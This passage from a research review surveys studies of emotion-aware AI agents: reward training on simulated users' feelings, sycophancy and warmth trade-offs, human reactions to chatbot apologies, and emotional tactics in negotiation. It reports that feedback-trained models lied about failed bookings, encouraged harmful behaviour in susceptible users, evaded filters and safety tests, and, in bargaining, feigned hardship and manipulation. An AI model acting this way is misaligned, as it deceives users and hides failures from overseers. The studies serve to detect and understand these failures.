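The style of the replies changed far more. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), the model moved from −4.5 to about +4. Praise and attempts to understand hidden feelings became much more common, while advice stayed rare. At the start of training, advice lowered the user's score, but the best version's advice tended to raise it. This style might suit somebody who wants to be heard after a bad day, but it would leave Maria with fewer appointments.

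Wang and colleagues also trained agents with more demanding simulated users, who expressed less of what they felt and accepted 33% of the agent's strategies instead of 52%. The version with reasoning scored only 66.4, and the version without it 19.8. These agents did worse than agents trained on the easier users, even in tests with the demanding users, probably because a user who is rarely pleased gives a weak model too few successes to learn from. In Shim and colleagues' experiments, harder simulated customers had improved a small booking agent, but that agent learned from example conversations rather than by trial and error.

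Deeraj S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) later tested the trained models in *Can You Break RLVER?* on simulated users who escalate, deny what happened earlier in the conversation, or demand unconditional agreement. The RLVER model that reasons before replying averaged 0.963 for the user's final emotional state, compared with 0.761 for the same model before training. But training made little difference on a separate measure of how well the model tracks the user's emotional state.

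### Approval from people who are easy to please

An earlier experiment showed how badly this kind of reward can go wrong. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to the users, training made the best-rated kinds of reply more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely, and the process started again. The researchers built four settings:

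| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chats | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie about it, or steer the person away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

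In the booking setting, which is the closest to Maria's case, the agent tries to book but gets an error that the user can't see. Users tend to rate the agent badly if it mentions the error, so after training the model often claimed that the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, for example because of the weather in New York, or kept asking for more details as if nothing had happened. Users didn't have to be gullible for this to happen, because they couldn't see what the agent had done.

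Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers reran the therapy-like chats with a mixture of users. A few depended on the chatbot, were easily convinced and approved of harmful encouragement, while the rest were independent and approved of good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It still did so when the susceptible users' descriptions did not call them gullible, because it could pick up other cues. As in the earlier seat-upgrade example, the model earned more reward by treating susceptible people differently.

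Mixing standard safety examples into the training, up to 75% of the data, was one of two remedies that worked poorly. It barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like chats but improved the model's results on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have been falsely reassured. Without any remedy, tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no difference between the trained model and the original, and they showed none at all when 2% of users were susceptible.

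The other remedy was to filter out harmful conversations before training, using a second language model, GPT-4o-mini. Several versions of the filter reduced harm in some settings, but none was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead. This subtler behaviour was harder for the filter to detect.

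The researchers chose what each simulated user would approve of, so the experiment can't show how often real people reward such replies. The models are also old. The same problem did appear in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the largest, which has 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

### Pleasing a few users or agreeing with everyone

About a quarter of RLVER's users have the same kind of weakness, in that they privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The model in the therapy-like chats could read about each user's character, but RLVER doesn't tell the agent which users have this weakness. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent learns when it can't easily tell such users from the others.

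They repeated RLVER's training with a newer language model as the simulated user, and changed only the share of users who wanted validation, from none to half. They then tested each trained model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half the posters at fault. The researchers counted a reply as an endorsement if it cleared the poster without naming any fault.

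Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. After training without validation-seeking users, the rate was 34% to 36%. It rose by 3 to 4 points with each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users. The model became more likely to endorse anyone, including people who did not want validation.

Ending a post with a request for honesty, such as asking to be told directly if the poster was wrong, made little difference. On average, training with validation-seeking users raised endorsement of at-fault posters by 11 points with such a request and 13 points without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

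An agent could endorse more people because it can no longer tell who is at fault, or because it can still tell but needs less to clear somebody. Zhang and colleagues separated the two with signal-detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements. Let H be the share of blameless posters that the model endorses and F the share of at-fault posters. Then

discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

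criterion c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means that it endorses more readily. The untrained model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of at-fault ones, which gives a d′ of 0.69 and a c of 0.07. A model that endorsed 75% and 49% would have almost the same d′, 0.70, but a c of −0.32. It would treat the two groups just as differently, but let many more at-fault people off.

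Raising the share of validation-seeking users from zero to half lowered the trained models' criterion by 0.46, while their discrimination stayed the same or rose slightly. Teaching the models more about who is at fault would therefore not solve the problem.

When the researchers let the agent see each user's goal during training, the result resembled that of Williams and colleagues. The model endorsed at least 96% of the people who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with most others. An agent therefore learns to flatter the people who reward flattery if it can recognise them, and otherwise flatters everyone to some extent.

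Endorsement still rose about three quarters as much when Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a language model's rating of the whole conversation. The rating instructions did not mention agreement. The rater could not see the user's goal or emotion score, but it could see the user's reactions, which may have been enough to pass on the preference for validation.

Five of six usable empathy-trained models released by other teams also endorsed at-fault people who asked for honesty more often than the models they came from did. Those models differ in many ways, so the cause is less certain. The researchers tried penalising endorsement during training, but the results varied from run to run, and endorsement sometimes increased. They recommend checking what the simulated users want, and perhaps adding users who reward being challenged.

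### Training models to sound warm

Developers can also make a model warmer without rewarding it for people's reactions, by training it on warm examples. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked them questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

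The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models on every test. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test.

The researchers then added a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model or the stakes. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Angry users also got less accurate answers from the warm models, but anger did not significantly change the gap compared with questions that had no added sentence. None of the added sentences expressed impatience, and an angry sentence attached to a trivia question does not closely resemble Maria's annoyance at an assistant that has failed her twice.

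Warmth also made the models more sycophantic. When the user stated a wrong belief, such as that the Earth is flat, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the originals. The gap was 12.1 points when the message also expressed an emotion, compared with 6.8 when it contained neither a wrong belief nor an emotion.

To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, a much better result than the warm models'. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar effect to training it to be warm, but the effect was smaller and less consistent. All the warm models except the smallest did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so routine testing could miss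 the problem.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and, as a comparison that the earlier study lacked, also trained models on ChatGPT's original replies with the tone unchanged. Their three models included Qwen3-8B, which is newer than any of the five that Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

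Training on the original replies lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points, compared with 5.9 for training on warm ones, across the three models and the tests of general knowledge, misconceptions and medicine that both teams used. Shi and colleagues conclude that the drop came mainly from training on long, varied chats and then testing on short factual questions.

That explanation doesn't account for the cold models, which learned from the same kind of chats and lost little accuracy. One possible reason is that short, direct replies are good training for factual questions. Another is that Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations, which may have disturbed the models more. Together, the two studies suggest that developers should not attribute every loss of accuracy to warmth, or assume that warmth is harmless.

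Further results from Shi and colleagues suggest that *uniform* warmth is a problem. They built a smaller training set with examples of the kinds of task in their tests, and wrote two versions of the replies. One was warm throughout, and the other was direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Scores for general knowledge, misconceptions and mathematics mostly fell by only a few points with either version. But the warm version lowered honesty by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. With the varied tone, the change ranged from an 8-point fall to a 20-point rise.

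The varied tone left most of the sycophancy in place: Llama-3.1-8B resisted the user's opinion in only 9.6% of answers, up from 3.7%. Prompting did not solve the problem either. GPT-4o-mini gave in 89% of the time even with the best of eight sets of instructions, which included explicit warnings against sycophancy.

### Acknowledging a feeling without agreeing with a claim

A reply to an upset person can fail by ignoring their feelings or by agreeing with an unsupported claim, and a single score for sycophancy or for warmth covers only one of these failures. *FIGS* (2026) describes a test that scores them separately. In one case, a frustrated user suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help drafting a complaint, but nothing shows that the delay was deliberate. A model might correctly explain this but ignore the user's frustration, or it might acknowledge the frustration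 but also agree with the accusation. A good reply recognises that the delay is frustrating without confirming or rejecting the accusation.

The test also covers how the model responds as the conversation continues. If the user repeats the accusation more forcefully or mentions their seniority, the model has no new reason to agree. A verified admission from the colleague would be a new reason, and refusing to change its position would then be a mistake. *FIGS* warns of a "paternalism trap", in which a model stops giving in to people but becomes cold and dismissive. If only sycophancy were scored, this would count as an improvement.

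Measures of warmth can mislead in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained models endorsed many more people who were at fault, but scored no higher on a common test of whether replies validate the user. The test counts a kind reply as validating even if it also says what the person did wrong, so a developer using it would see no difference between "That sounds exhausting, but you did break your promise" and "That sounds exhausting, and you did nothing wrong."

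For the clinic, training should therefore treat "I'm sorry, you've had to tell me that twice" differently from "You're right, we obviously don't want evening patients." Both might calm Maria, but the log shows that she did have to repeat herself, while there is no evidence that the clinic doesn't want evening patients.

### What separates good results from bad ones

A task reward seems to help most when it does not depend on what the user believes. LUSTER counts a conversation as a failure if it does not complete a booking that the user needed. In the booking setting of Williams and colleagues, approval was the only reward, so the agent was rewarded for hiding a failed booking. Tracer, the method described earlier for training on emotional customers, is stricter than LUSTER because a contented customer can never make up for a failed task. Adding the emotion reward to the task reward did not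 measurably harm LUSTER, but most of the gain in task success would have occurred without the emotion reward.

Emotional support has no database to check a reply against, so the result of training depends more on what the simulated users want. When Zhang and colleagues left out the validation-seeking users, RLVER's training did not raise endorsement, even though the reward was still the user's emotion. That is encouraging, but a developer who uses real ratings cannot choose the users in the same way, and some people who come to a companion app after a quarrel will want to hear that they were right.

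It is less clear whether a longer horizon helps. LUSTER's emotion reward covers a single reply, the conversations in the manipulation experiments had one or two turns, and RLVER rewards the simulated person's mood at the end of a conversation of up to ten turns. RLVER still taught models to endorse people too readily, because the simulated person felt good at the end of the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase. They expect that better long-horizon methods would make manipulation more effective, since an agent could then set it up over several turns.

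Whether the reward comes after the consequences may matter more than the number of turns. A reward based on whether Maria saw a dentist after 6 p.m. would count a false promise of an evening appointment as a failure. But it would arrive weeks later and only once per patient, so an agent would learn from it much more slowly.

All of the reinforcement learning described here used simulated users. Only LUSTER's experiments also tested the trained agent with real people, who were paid to complete assigned tasks and had no appointment of their own at stake. Williams and colleagues decided against training on real people because it would be expensive and possibly unethical. They cite instead a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human evaluators' ratings taught models to mislead the evaluators. The stakes in that study were lower than in theirs, but its result makes it harder to dismiss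 these failures as a product of simulated users.

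## Experiments on how people react when a system responds to their frustration

To test whether a sympathetic reply helps, researchers need real people who are frustrated. They usually obstruct volunteers on purpose or ask them to imagine a bad experience, then vary how the system responds and compare what people do or report afterwards.

### The computer that apologised

*This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (Klein, Moon and Picard, 1999) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, and the three researchers published a fuller account in 2002. They told 70 participants that they were testing a new web game and could win $100. Each participant had five minutes to steer a character and collect treasure. For half of them, the game kept freezing while the clock ran. According to Klein's master's thesis on the same experiment, *Computer Response to User Frustration* (1999), the game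 froze nine times for a total of 81 seconds, mostly towards the end.

The computer then gave each player one of three questionnaires. The first ignored the player's feelings and left no room to mention the freezes. The second let players vent by describing the problem and how they felt. The third offered support by asking how frustrated the player was and replying to the answer, for example, "Wow, it sounds like you felt really frustrated playing this game." It asked whether that was right and let the player correct it, then expressed empathy and added, "This computer apologizes to you for its part in giving you a crummy experience." All three had the same chatty tone, so friendliness alone can't explain the results.

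Everyone then played again, without freezes or a prize. They had to play for three minutes and could go on for up to 20. The researchers had made the game dull so that people would have little reason to continue. These are the results for the players whose first game had frozen, with about 12 in each group:

| Questionnaire | Average time in second game | Players who reached the time limit |
|---|---|---|
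| Ignored feelings | 11 min 38 s | 3 |
| Let players vent | 9 min 0 s | 0 |
| Offered support | 16 min 7 s | 5 |

Players who got support stayed significantly longer than those in the other groups. The difference between the players who vented and those who were ignored could be due to chance, so there is no evidence that inviting people to complain helps if the system doesn't respond.

### Relief, or just more time in the game?

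Klein and colleagues took the longer play as a sign of relief. They reasoned that people who still resented the game would have quit sooner.

Players' own ratings do not confirm this, since neither frustration after the questionnaire nor satisfaction after the second game differed significantly between the groups. Klein reasonably considers such ratings unreliable, but also used them to confirm that the freezes had caused frustration. Two of the 12 supported players reported more frustration after the questionnaire than before it and still played until the time limit, so people can evidently keep playing without feeling relieved.

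Support also lengthened play for people whose first game had run smoothly. They may have needed some relief too, since nearly everyone found the game a little frustrating. But they may also have played longer because a polite computer made them feel they ought to cooperate. With groups this small, chance could also have affected the results, as could selection, because Klein assigned people partly according to which version of the software was working that day.

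Even if the supported players did feel better, staying longer was not obviously good for them. The game was boring, and a player who left after three minutes may have chosen better. Klein and colleagues mention possible misuse of their approach in the abstract of the 2002 version. Researchers who study how companion chatbots respond to goodbyes treat longer stays as a possible sign of manipulation. A better test would give people something more worthwhile to leave for, then ask them the next day whether they were glad they had stayed.

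### A message that raised frustration and moved the blame

Baylor, Warren and colleagues (2005) got a seemingly opposite result in *The impact of frustration-mitigating messages delivered by an interface agent*. They invited students to fill in a web survey for a cinema ticket, then blocked them with an error message. An animated character called Survey Sam apologised, expressed empathy or stayed silent.

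Students who received an apology or an empathetic message reported significantly more frustration than those who received no message. They blamed the program for their frustration, while the students who received no message blamed themselves. Students also found the empathetic message more believable and sincere than the apology.

The program was at fault, so the messages gave students a more accurate view of what had happened. They may also have made students more willing to admit that they were annoyed. An agent trained only to lower reported frustration would learn not to send such messages. In Maria's case, "Sorry, I missed that you need an evening" would be courteous and would also show her that she hadn't worded her request badly. The same apology would mislead someone who had typed the wrong date.

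This evidence is limited because only 30 of the 57 students who responded to the invitation completed the survey, or about ten per message. If the messages affected who gave up, the comparison could be badly distorted.

### Angry customers and humanlike chatbots

People may also react to how human a chatbot seems. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) analysed 461,689 chats between customers and a telecom company's chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon face and a page listing its likes and dislikes. Every customer saw the same character, so the researchers counted how often customers used its name, as a sign of treating it like a person. They measured anger by the share of angry words in a customer's messages.

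Among customers who used angry words, those who called the chatbot by name tended to give lower satisfaction ratings, but using the name made no clear difference among other customers. Only 7.5% of the chats had a rating, though the researchers adjusted for this. It is also hard to tell cause from effect, because a customer may start using a chatbot's name out of exasperation.

The researchers therefore ran four experiments with online participants, who imagined having trouble with a camera purchase and then used a simulated chatbot. The chatbot was called either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which called itself "I" and usually had a face. One version of the story added long waits on hold and transfers between employees to make people angry. This table covers only people who read that version. Satisfaction is out of 5 stars and the other ratings are out of 7.

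| What people rated | Participants in the experiment | Plain chatbot | Humanlike chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 197 | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| The company, problem left open | 365 | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| Intention to buy | 171 | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| The company, no warning | 302 | 4.63 | 3.90 |
| The company, after a warning not to expect much | 302 | 4.25 | 4.32 |

People who read the neutral story were about equally satisfied with both chatbots. In a parallel experiment with a sad story, the humanlike chatbot raised satisfaction from 1.90 stars to 2.53, so a humanlike chatbot does not lower satisfaction in every kind of bad mood.

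Crolic and colleagues attribute the penalty to higher expectations. A name and a face lead people to expect a chatbot to take action and solve problems. Before the chat, people rated their expectations of Jamie at 5.50 out of 7 and of the plain chatbot at 4.94. The two chatbots then did the same things, and people rated their performance about equally, at 3.88 and 4.09. Performance therefore fell short of expectations by about 1.6 points for Jamie and about 0.9 for the plain chatbot. On this theory, everyone is disappointed, but angry people look for someone to blame, and they punish the company.

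Two further results fit the theory. The chatbot's humanlike features no longer made a significant difference to how people rated the company when the chatbot solved the problem, or when Jamie began by warning people not to get their hopes too high. The evidence that angry people punish disappointment more is weaker, because a test of whether expectations mattered more for angry participants than for neutral ones was not significant.

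It is also unclear how far these results apply to frustration. In a pretest for the satisfaction experiment, people rated how angry and how frustrated they thought each story would make them, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The angry story scored 6.06 out of 7, but the "neutral" one still scored 5.46. People in Klein's experiment, by contrast, reported almost no anger even when they were quite frustrated. If Maria isn't blaming anyone, she might react more like them than like an angry customer. Crolic and colleagues also varied only the chatbot's name, face and wording, so their experiments can't show whether acknowledging someone's anger is a mistake.

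### Sympathy compared with a better answer

Recent experiments with language models suggest that competence reduces people's frustration more than warmth does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising a model's competence from the lowest level to the highest reduced frustration by about 2.2 points, while doing the same for warmth reduced it by 0.7. Most of each reduction came from moving from the lowest level to the middle one. Showing a moderate understanding of the person's perspective, instead of very little, reduced frustration by 0.6. Developers of a cold and incompetent assistant therefore have more to gain from improving its competence first, and making an already fairly warm assistant warmer would help little.

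When an assistant solves the problem, sympathy may add very little. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), 14 people used an emotionally sensitive chatbot and 16 used a plain one. Negative emotion fell from an average of 2.49 to 1.90 over the conversation, with no significant difference between the chatbots. Both chatbots resolved people's problems about equally often. With 30 people, the experiment would probably have detected only a very large difference.

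A much larger experiment found the same only for conversations that went smoothly. In *No Hard Feelings*, Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues (2026) had 394 people ask a bank's voice assistant about a missing $500 transfer. For half, the assistant repeatedly misunderstood their answers before resolving the issue. One version of the assistant detected emotion in the caller's voice and responded with supportive language and an adjusted tone. The other was polite but never mentioned feelings.

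People rated the empathic and plain versions of the assistant about equally when there were no misunderstandings. When there were misunderstandings, satisfaction averaged 4.34 for the empathic version and 3.36 for the plain one, and verbal aggression averaged 3.79 and 4.22 respectively. Anger in callers' voices rose over the conversation with the plain version but not with the empathic one.

This is the closest of these experiments to Maria's situation, and it supports acknowledging a failure. But one of the researchers works at Hume AI, the technology company that makes the voice system. The same system also produced the anger scores, so the voice results, unlike the satisfaction ratings, need checking with an independent measure.

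The researchers say their result contradicts earlier findings that humanlike features can backfire, but it may conflict less with Crolic and colleagues' findings than it seems to. Crolic and colleagues' humanlike chatbot did no harm when it solved the problem, and the bank's assistant always solved it in the end. It is still unknown whether sympathy would have helped callers whose $500 stayed missing.

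### When sympathy irritates

Three other experiments are harder to reconcile with the bank result. *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (University of South Florida, 2026) describes work by Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang on customer-service chatbots, including one experiment with a live language model. When the chatbot acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions, it often triggered reactance, the resentment people feel when something threatens their control or crosses a boundary. Customers disliked the idea that a machine could recognise their emotions. They also saw the chatbot as less competent and were less satisfied with the service. The university's summary gives no effect sizes, so the size of the harm is unclear.

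In an earlier paper, *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (2022), the same three researchers, Han, Yin and Zhang, argue that sympathy over a bad purchase makes a chatbot seem warmer, while sympathy over its own failure makes it seem less competent. They describe their evidence as only suggestive, and the bank experiment is evidence against their argument, since the assistant there was sympathetic about misunderstandings it had caused.

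The wording may matter too. Maria has good reason to doubt a program's claim that it shares her frustration, but she can see that "You've had to tell me that twice" is true. None of these experiments compared the two kinds of sentence directly.

Repetition and vagueness also seem to irritate people. In a pilot study for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people tried chatbots that coach them to exercise. By median rating, they found the version without empathy more enjoyable and satisfying, but the empathetic one easier to use. The empathetic version also seemed slightly less natural, which the researchers attribute to its longer replies and the empathy it expressed in every message. One participant, however, found the version without empathy "very rote". In *MATE* (2025), conversations between 29 young Koreans and a language model revealed two similar faults, a formulaic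 tone and generic validation that didn't fit what the person had said.

### Which apology people prefer

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a fictional user called Alice. Participants chose between two apologies at a time, drawn from three types: a bare "I'm sorry", an empathic apology about the harm to Alice, and an explanation of how the mistake happened. The same correction followed every apology.

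People generally preferred explanations, but this depended on the chatbot's mistake. They favoured the empathic apology when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to Alice because she was a woman, and had no clear preference when it had invented an academic reference.

This suggests that an apology should address whatever the mistake has damaged. Bias can be insulting, so it makes sense to acknowledge the hurt. Maria mainly needs to know whether the assistant has understood her this time, so it could write: "Sorry, I searched the whole day instead of evenings only. Here is what we have after six." But participants were choosing an apology for Alice, not receiving one while annoyed. Every mistake in the study also ended with a successful correction, so the study did not test how people react when an assistant apologises and then repeats the mistake.

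### Asking about a feeling or inferring it

An agent can ask people how they feel or work it out from their words or voice. Klein's program asked, and let people correct its summary. The bank's assistant inferred callers' emotions from their voices. Both got good results, but the experiments differ in almost every other way, so they can't show which method is better.

An agent that asks people how they feel needs no detector and is less likely to misread them. Asking might also seem less intrusive to people who dislike a machine recognising their emotions. But asking isn't enough by itself. The questionnaire that let players vent invited them to describe their feelings, and they stayed no longer than players whose feelings were ignored. Klein's players also had to answer before they could continue, whereas people in a real chat can leave.

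A system can also ask beforehand. In *SENSE-7* (2025), a study lasting about four weeks, people rated how much empathy they wanted for a task before they talked to an AI agent about it. A lasting preference such as "keep it brief" could save a hurried patient like Tom from explaining himself each time. It would help Maria less, because she had no reason to expect trouble when she opened the chat.

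### Handing over to a human

In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychology researchers Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe a study in which people rated empathetic responses from AI as better than those from humans and felt more heard. Given a choice, most still preferred empathy from a human, though some chose the AI. The study was not about customer service, but it suggests that good ratings for the messages a clinic's assistant writes don't show whether patients would rather talk to the receptionist.

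None of these experiments tested an immediate transfer to a human. The closest evidence is the experiment by Crolic and colleagues in which the chatbot either answered the customer's questions or left them partly open and promised that an employee would get in touch. Angry participants rated the company 5.36 out of 7 when the chatbot answered and 4.68 when it promised a follow-up. The chatbot also gave vaguer product information in the second case, so the promise may not explain the whole difference. Still, a promised call delays the solution, so if Maria has to wait until Thursday for the receptionist to ring, she may reasonably prefer an assistant that can search the evening slots now.

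### What short experiments miss

As in the human trial of LUSTER, many participants were not dealing with a problem of their own. Crolic and colleagues' volunteers imagined a broken camera or a delivery that might come too late, and nobody in the bank experiment had really lost $500. Klein and Baylor obstructed people, but those people could lose at most a prize or a cinema ticket. Someone locked out of a bank account might care much less about sympathy or need it more.

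Most of the conversations were also short, and an apology that works once may annoy people by the fifth time. The coaching pilot provides some weak evidence of this, but another, longer study of exercise coaching found a benefit. According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard had people use an exercise adviser called Laura for a month. People whose version of Laura asked about their feelings and responded to them were more willing to continue working with it, and felt more strongly that it cared about them. That version also made small talk and changed its language over time, so empathy may not have been the cause. People's willingness to continue with Laura also doesn't show that they exercised more.

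None of these experiments set out to test impatience on its own, which is the biggest gap for Tom. The freezes in Klein's game made people wait and kept them from reaching the treasure, so they probably caused both impatience and frustration. A direct test would give people a real deadline and an assistant that makes no mistakes, then compare acknowledging their hurry with asking one fewer question.

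## Experiments on bargaining, persuasion and keeping people talking

When the dental clinic's assistant finds Maria an evening appointment, both Maria and the clinic benefit. But a buyer and a seller want different prices, and the company behind a companion app may earn more if people keep chatting longer than they intended. In such settings, an agent can get a high reward while leaving the person it talks to worse off, and skill at handling emotion may add to the harm.

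### Emotion as a bargaining move

A bargaining agent can try to read the other side's emotion, and it can also display an emotion to influence the other side. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied displayed emotion in *EvoEmo*, using a language model as a buyer haggling over items from online classified advertisements. Before each message, a program picks one of seven states for the buyer (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral) and adds an instruction such as "You feel angry" to the model's prompt. The program chooses using a table of probabilities for moving from each state to each possible next state.

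The researchers improved this table by imitating evolution. They started with a set of random tables, had a buyer haggle with each, and favoured the ones that earned the highest reward. They then recombined and randomly altered these to make the next generation, and stopped after five generations. Apart from a constant factor, the reward for a deal is

reward = share of the possible discount / (1 + log of the number of turns)

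and a failed negotiation earns nothing. The possible discount is the gap between the asking price and the seller's cost. If a seller asks $100 for something that cost $60, a price of $80 gives the buyer half of it. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the buyer told the truth.

GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played both buyer and seller, making nine pairings. In all nine, the evolved buyer saved more than a buyer with no emotional instructions or with one fixed emotion. It also closed almost every deal and needed fewer turns. In a separate test, the buyer's savings rose from 11.4% after one generation to 41.7% after five, and its success rate rose from 90% to 100%.

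However, as well as using emotion, the evolved buyer had practised against the same sellers it met in the test, while the buyers it beat had no practice. Evolving some other feature of the messages, such as their length, might have produced part of the same gain. The table also does not include how the seller seems to feel, so the gains cannot come from reading the seller's emotion.

Some of the displays of emotion were dishonest. In one published conversation, a program playing a tearful car buyer claimed that medical bills had left it only $2,000 to spend, then agreed to pay $2,500. The seller was also a program, but the same message to a person would be a lie meant to win sympathy.

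Some sellers set arbitrary deadlines or made false claims about demand. Long and colleagues warn that an agent can use its reading of emotion to time such pressure, claiming that supply is short when a buyer hesitates and refusing to lower the price when a buyer is keen. The assistant in the seat-upgrade example timed its pitches this way. But the experiment does not demonstrate such timing, because only the buyer's emotions evolved. The sellers had no emotional instructions and no training, so their tactics probably came from sales talk in the text that language models learn from.

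### Adding a reading of the other side

Long, Liu and Xu (2026), in *EmoMAS*, built an agent that does read its counterpart. After each message, a language model labels the counterpart's emotion, and three advisers suggest an emotion for the reply. One looks up the pair of emotions in a table of payoffs, one learns from rewards during the negotiation, and one judges which emotion would be psychologically plausible. The system then scores each emotion:

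score = sum over advisers of (adviser's reliability × adviser's confidence in that emotion)

It displays the emotion with the highest score, and updates each adviser's reliability as the negotiation goes on.

Language models again negotiated with each other, this time over repaying a debt, scheduling surgery, how long an injured survivor would wait for rescue, and a student's bedtime. This table compares EmoMAS with a plain agent when GPT-4o-mini played both sides. The outcome score measures how far the result moved in the agent's favour.

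| Task | Success, plain agent | Success, EmoMAS | Outcome, plain agent | Outcome, EmoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 90% | 100% | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Surgery | 86% | 84% | 85.7 | 86.4 |
| Rescue | 25% | 65% | 21.6 | 26.7 |
| Bedtime | 60% | 75% | 57.3 | 75.6 |

The success rate rose sharply in the rescue task but fell slightly in the surgery task. The outcome scores are too uncertain to establish a gain in any of the four tasks. In the rescue task, for example, the margin of error runs from 4.5 to 40.2 for the plain agent and from 8.4 to 51.8 for EmoMAS.

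Telling the plain agent to choose an emotion for itself worked as well as EmoMAS in the bedtime task (75% success) but hardly helped in the rescue task (26%). None of the comparisons removes only the step of reading the counterpart's emotion, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from that step.

EmoMAS also gave some protection against a counterpart that used pressure, succeeding 50% of the time in surgery scheduling, compared with 20% for the plain agent. But it also used manipulation itself. When the survivor in the rescue task put pressure on the agents, GPT-5 judged the manipulation rate to be 51% for EmoMAS, 62% for the payoff table alone and 42% for the plausibility adviser alone. With a much smaller model, the rates were 65%, 70% and 54%. Misleading an injured person who is waiting for rescue is especially serious. The comparison did not include the plain agent, so it does not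 show whether choosing emotions strategically made manipulation more common.

In *EmoDistill*, Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested displayed emotion more directly. They trained a small model on 8,000 recorded negotiations between language models for each task. One part of the system learned which of 28 emotion labels to use at each point, and another learned how to put that emotion into words. On 20 new debt cases, the full system scored 72.2% on a measure that counts a failed negotiation as zero, compared with 38.4% for a version trained without emotion labels.

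Most of that difference came from closing more deals. The full system reached agreement in 90% of cases, compared with 50% for the version without emotion. The deals they closed were about equally good, at 80.2% and 76.7%. The benefit depended on the task and the opponent. In the rescue task, the full system scored 30.0%, while the same small model scored 37.9% before training. On debts, its score fell to 13.3% against a smaller opponent. The researchers say the method is suitable only for negotiations between programs and nobody should use it to manipulate people.

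### When anger costs the deal

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, studied how each emotion affects bargaining when it stays fixed. Five language models, each playing both sides, haggled over 350 real products. The buyer and seller were each assigned one of five emotions or a neutral state, covering all 36 combinations. In half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so pairs that respected their limits could agree at most half the time.

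| Buyer's emotion | Share ending in a deal | Average discount in those deals | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 13.6 |
| Neutral | 15.3% | 8.6% | 10.6 |
| Surprise | 13.1% | 8.0% | 12.7 |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 10.0% | 11.8 |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 13.9 |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 6.1 |

Sellers cut their prices almost three times as fast per turn for angry buyers as for happy ones, but 87% of the negotiations with an angry buyer ended in rejection, so a purchasing agent set to act angry would rarely complete a purchase. Fearful buyers got the largest discounts in the few deals they made. The seller's emotion mattered less, partly because the buyer had the final say. Angry sellers made deals in 6% of negotiations and surprised sellers in 18%.

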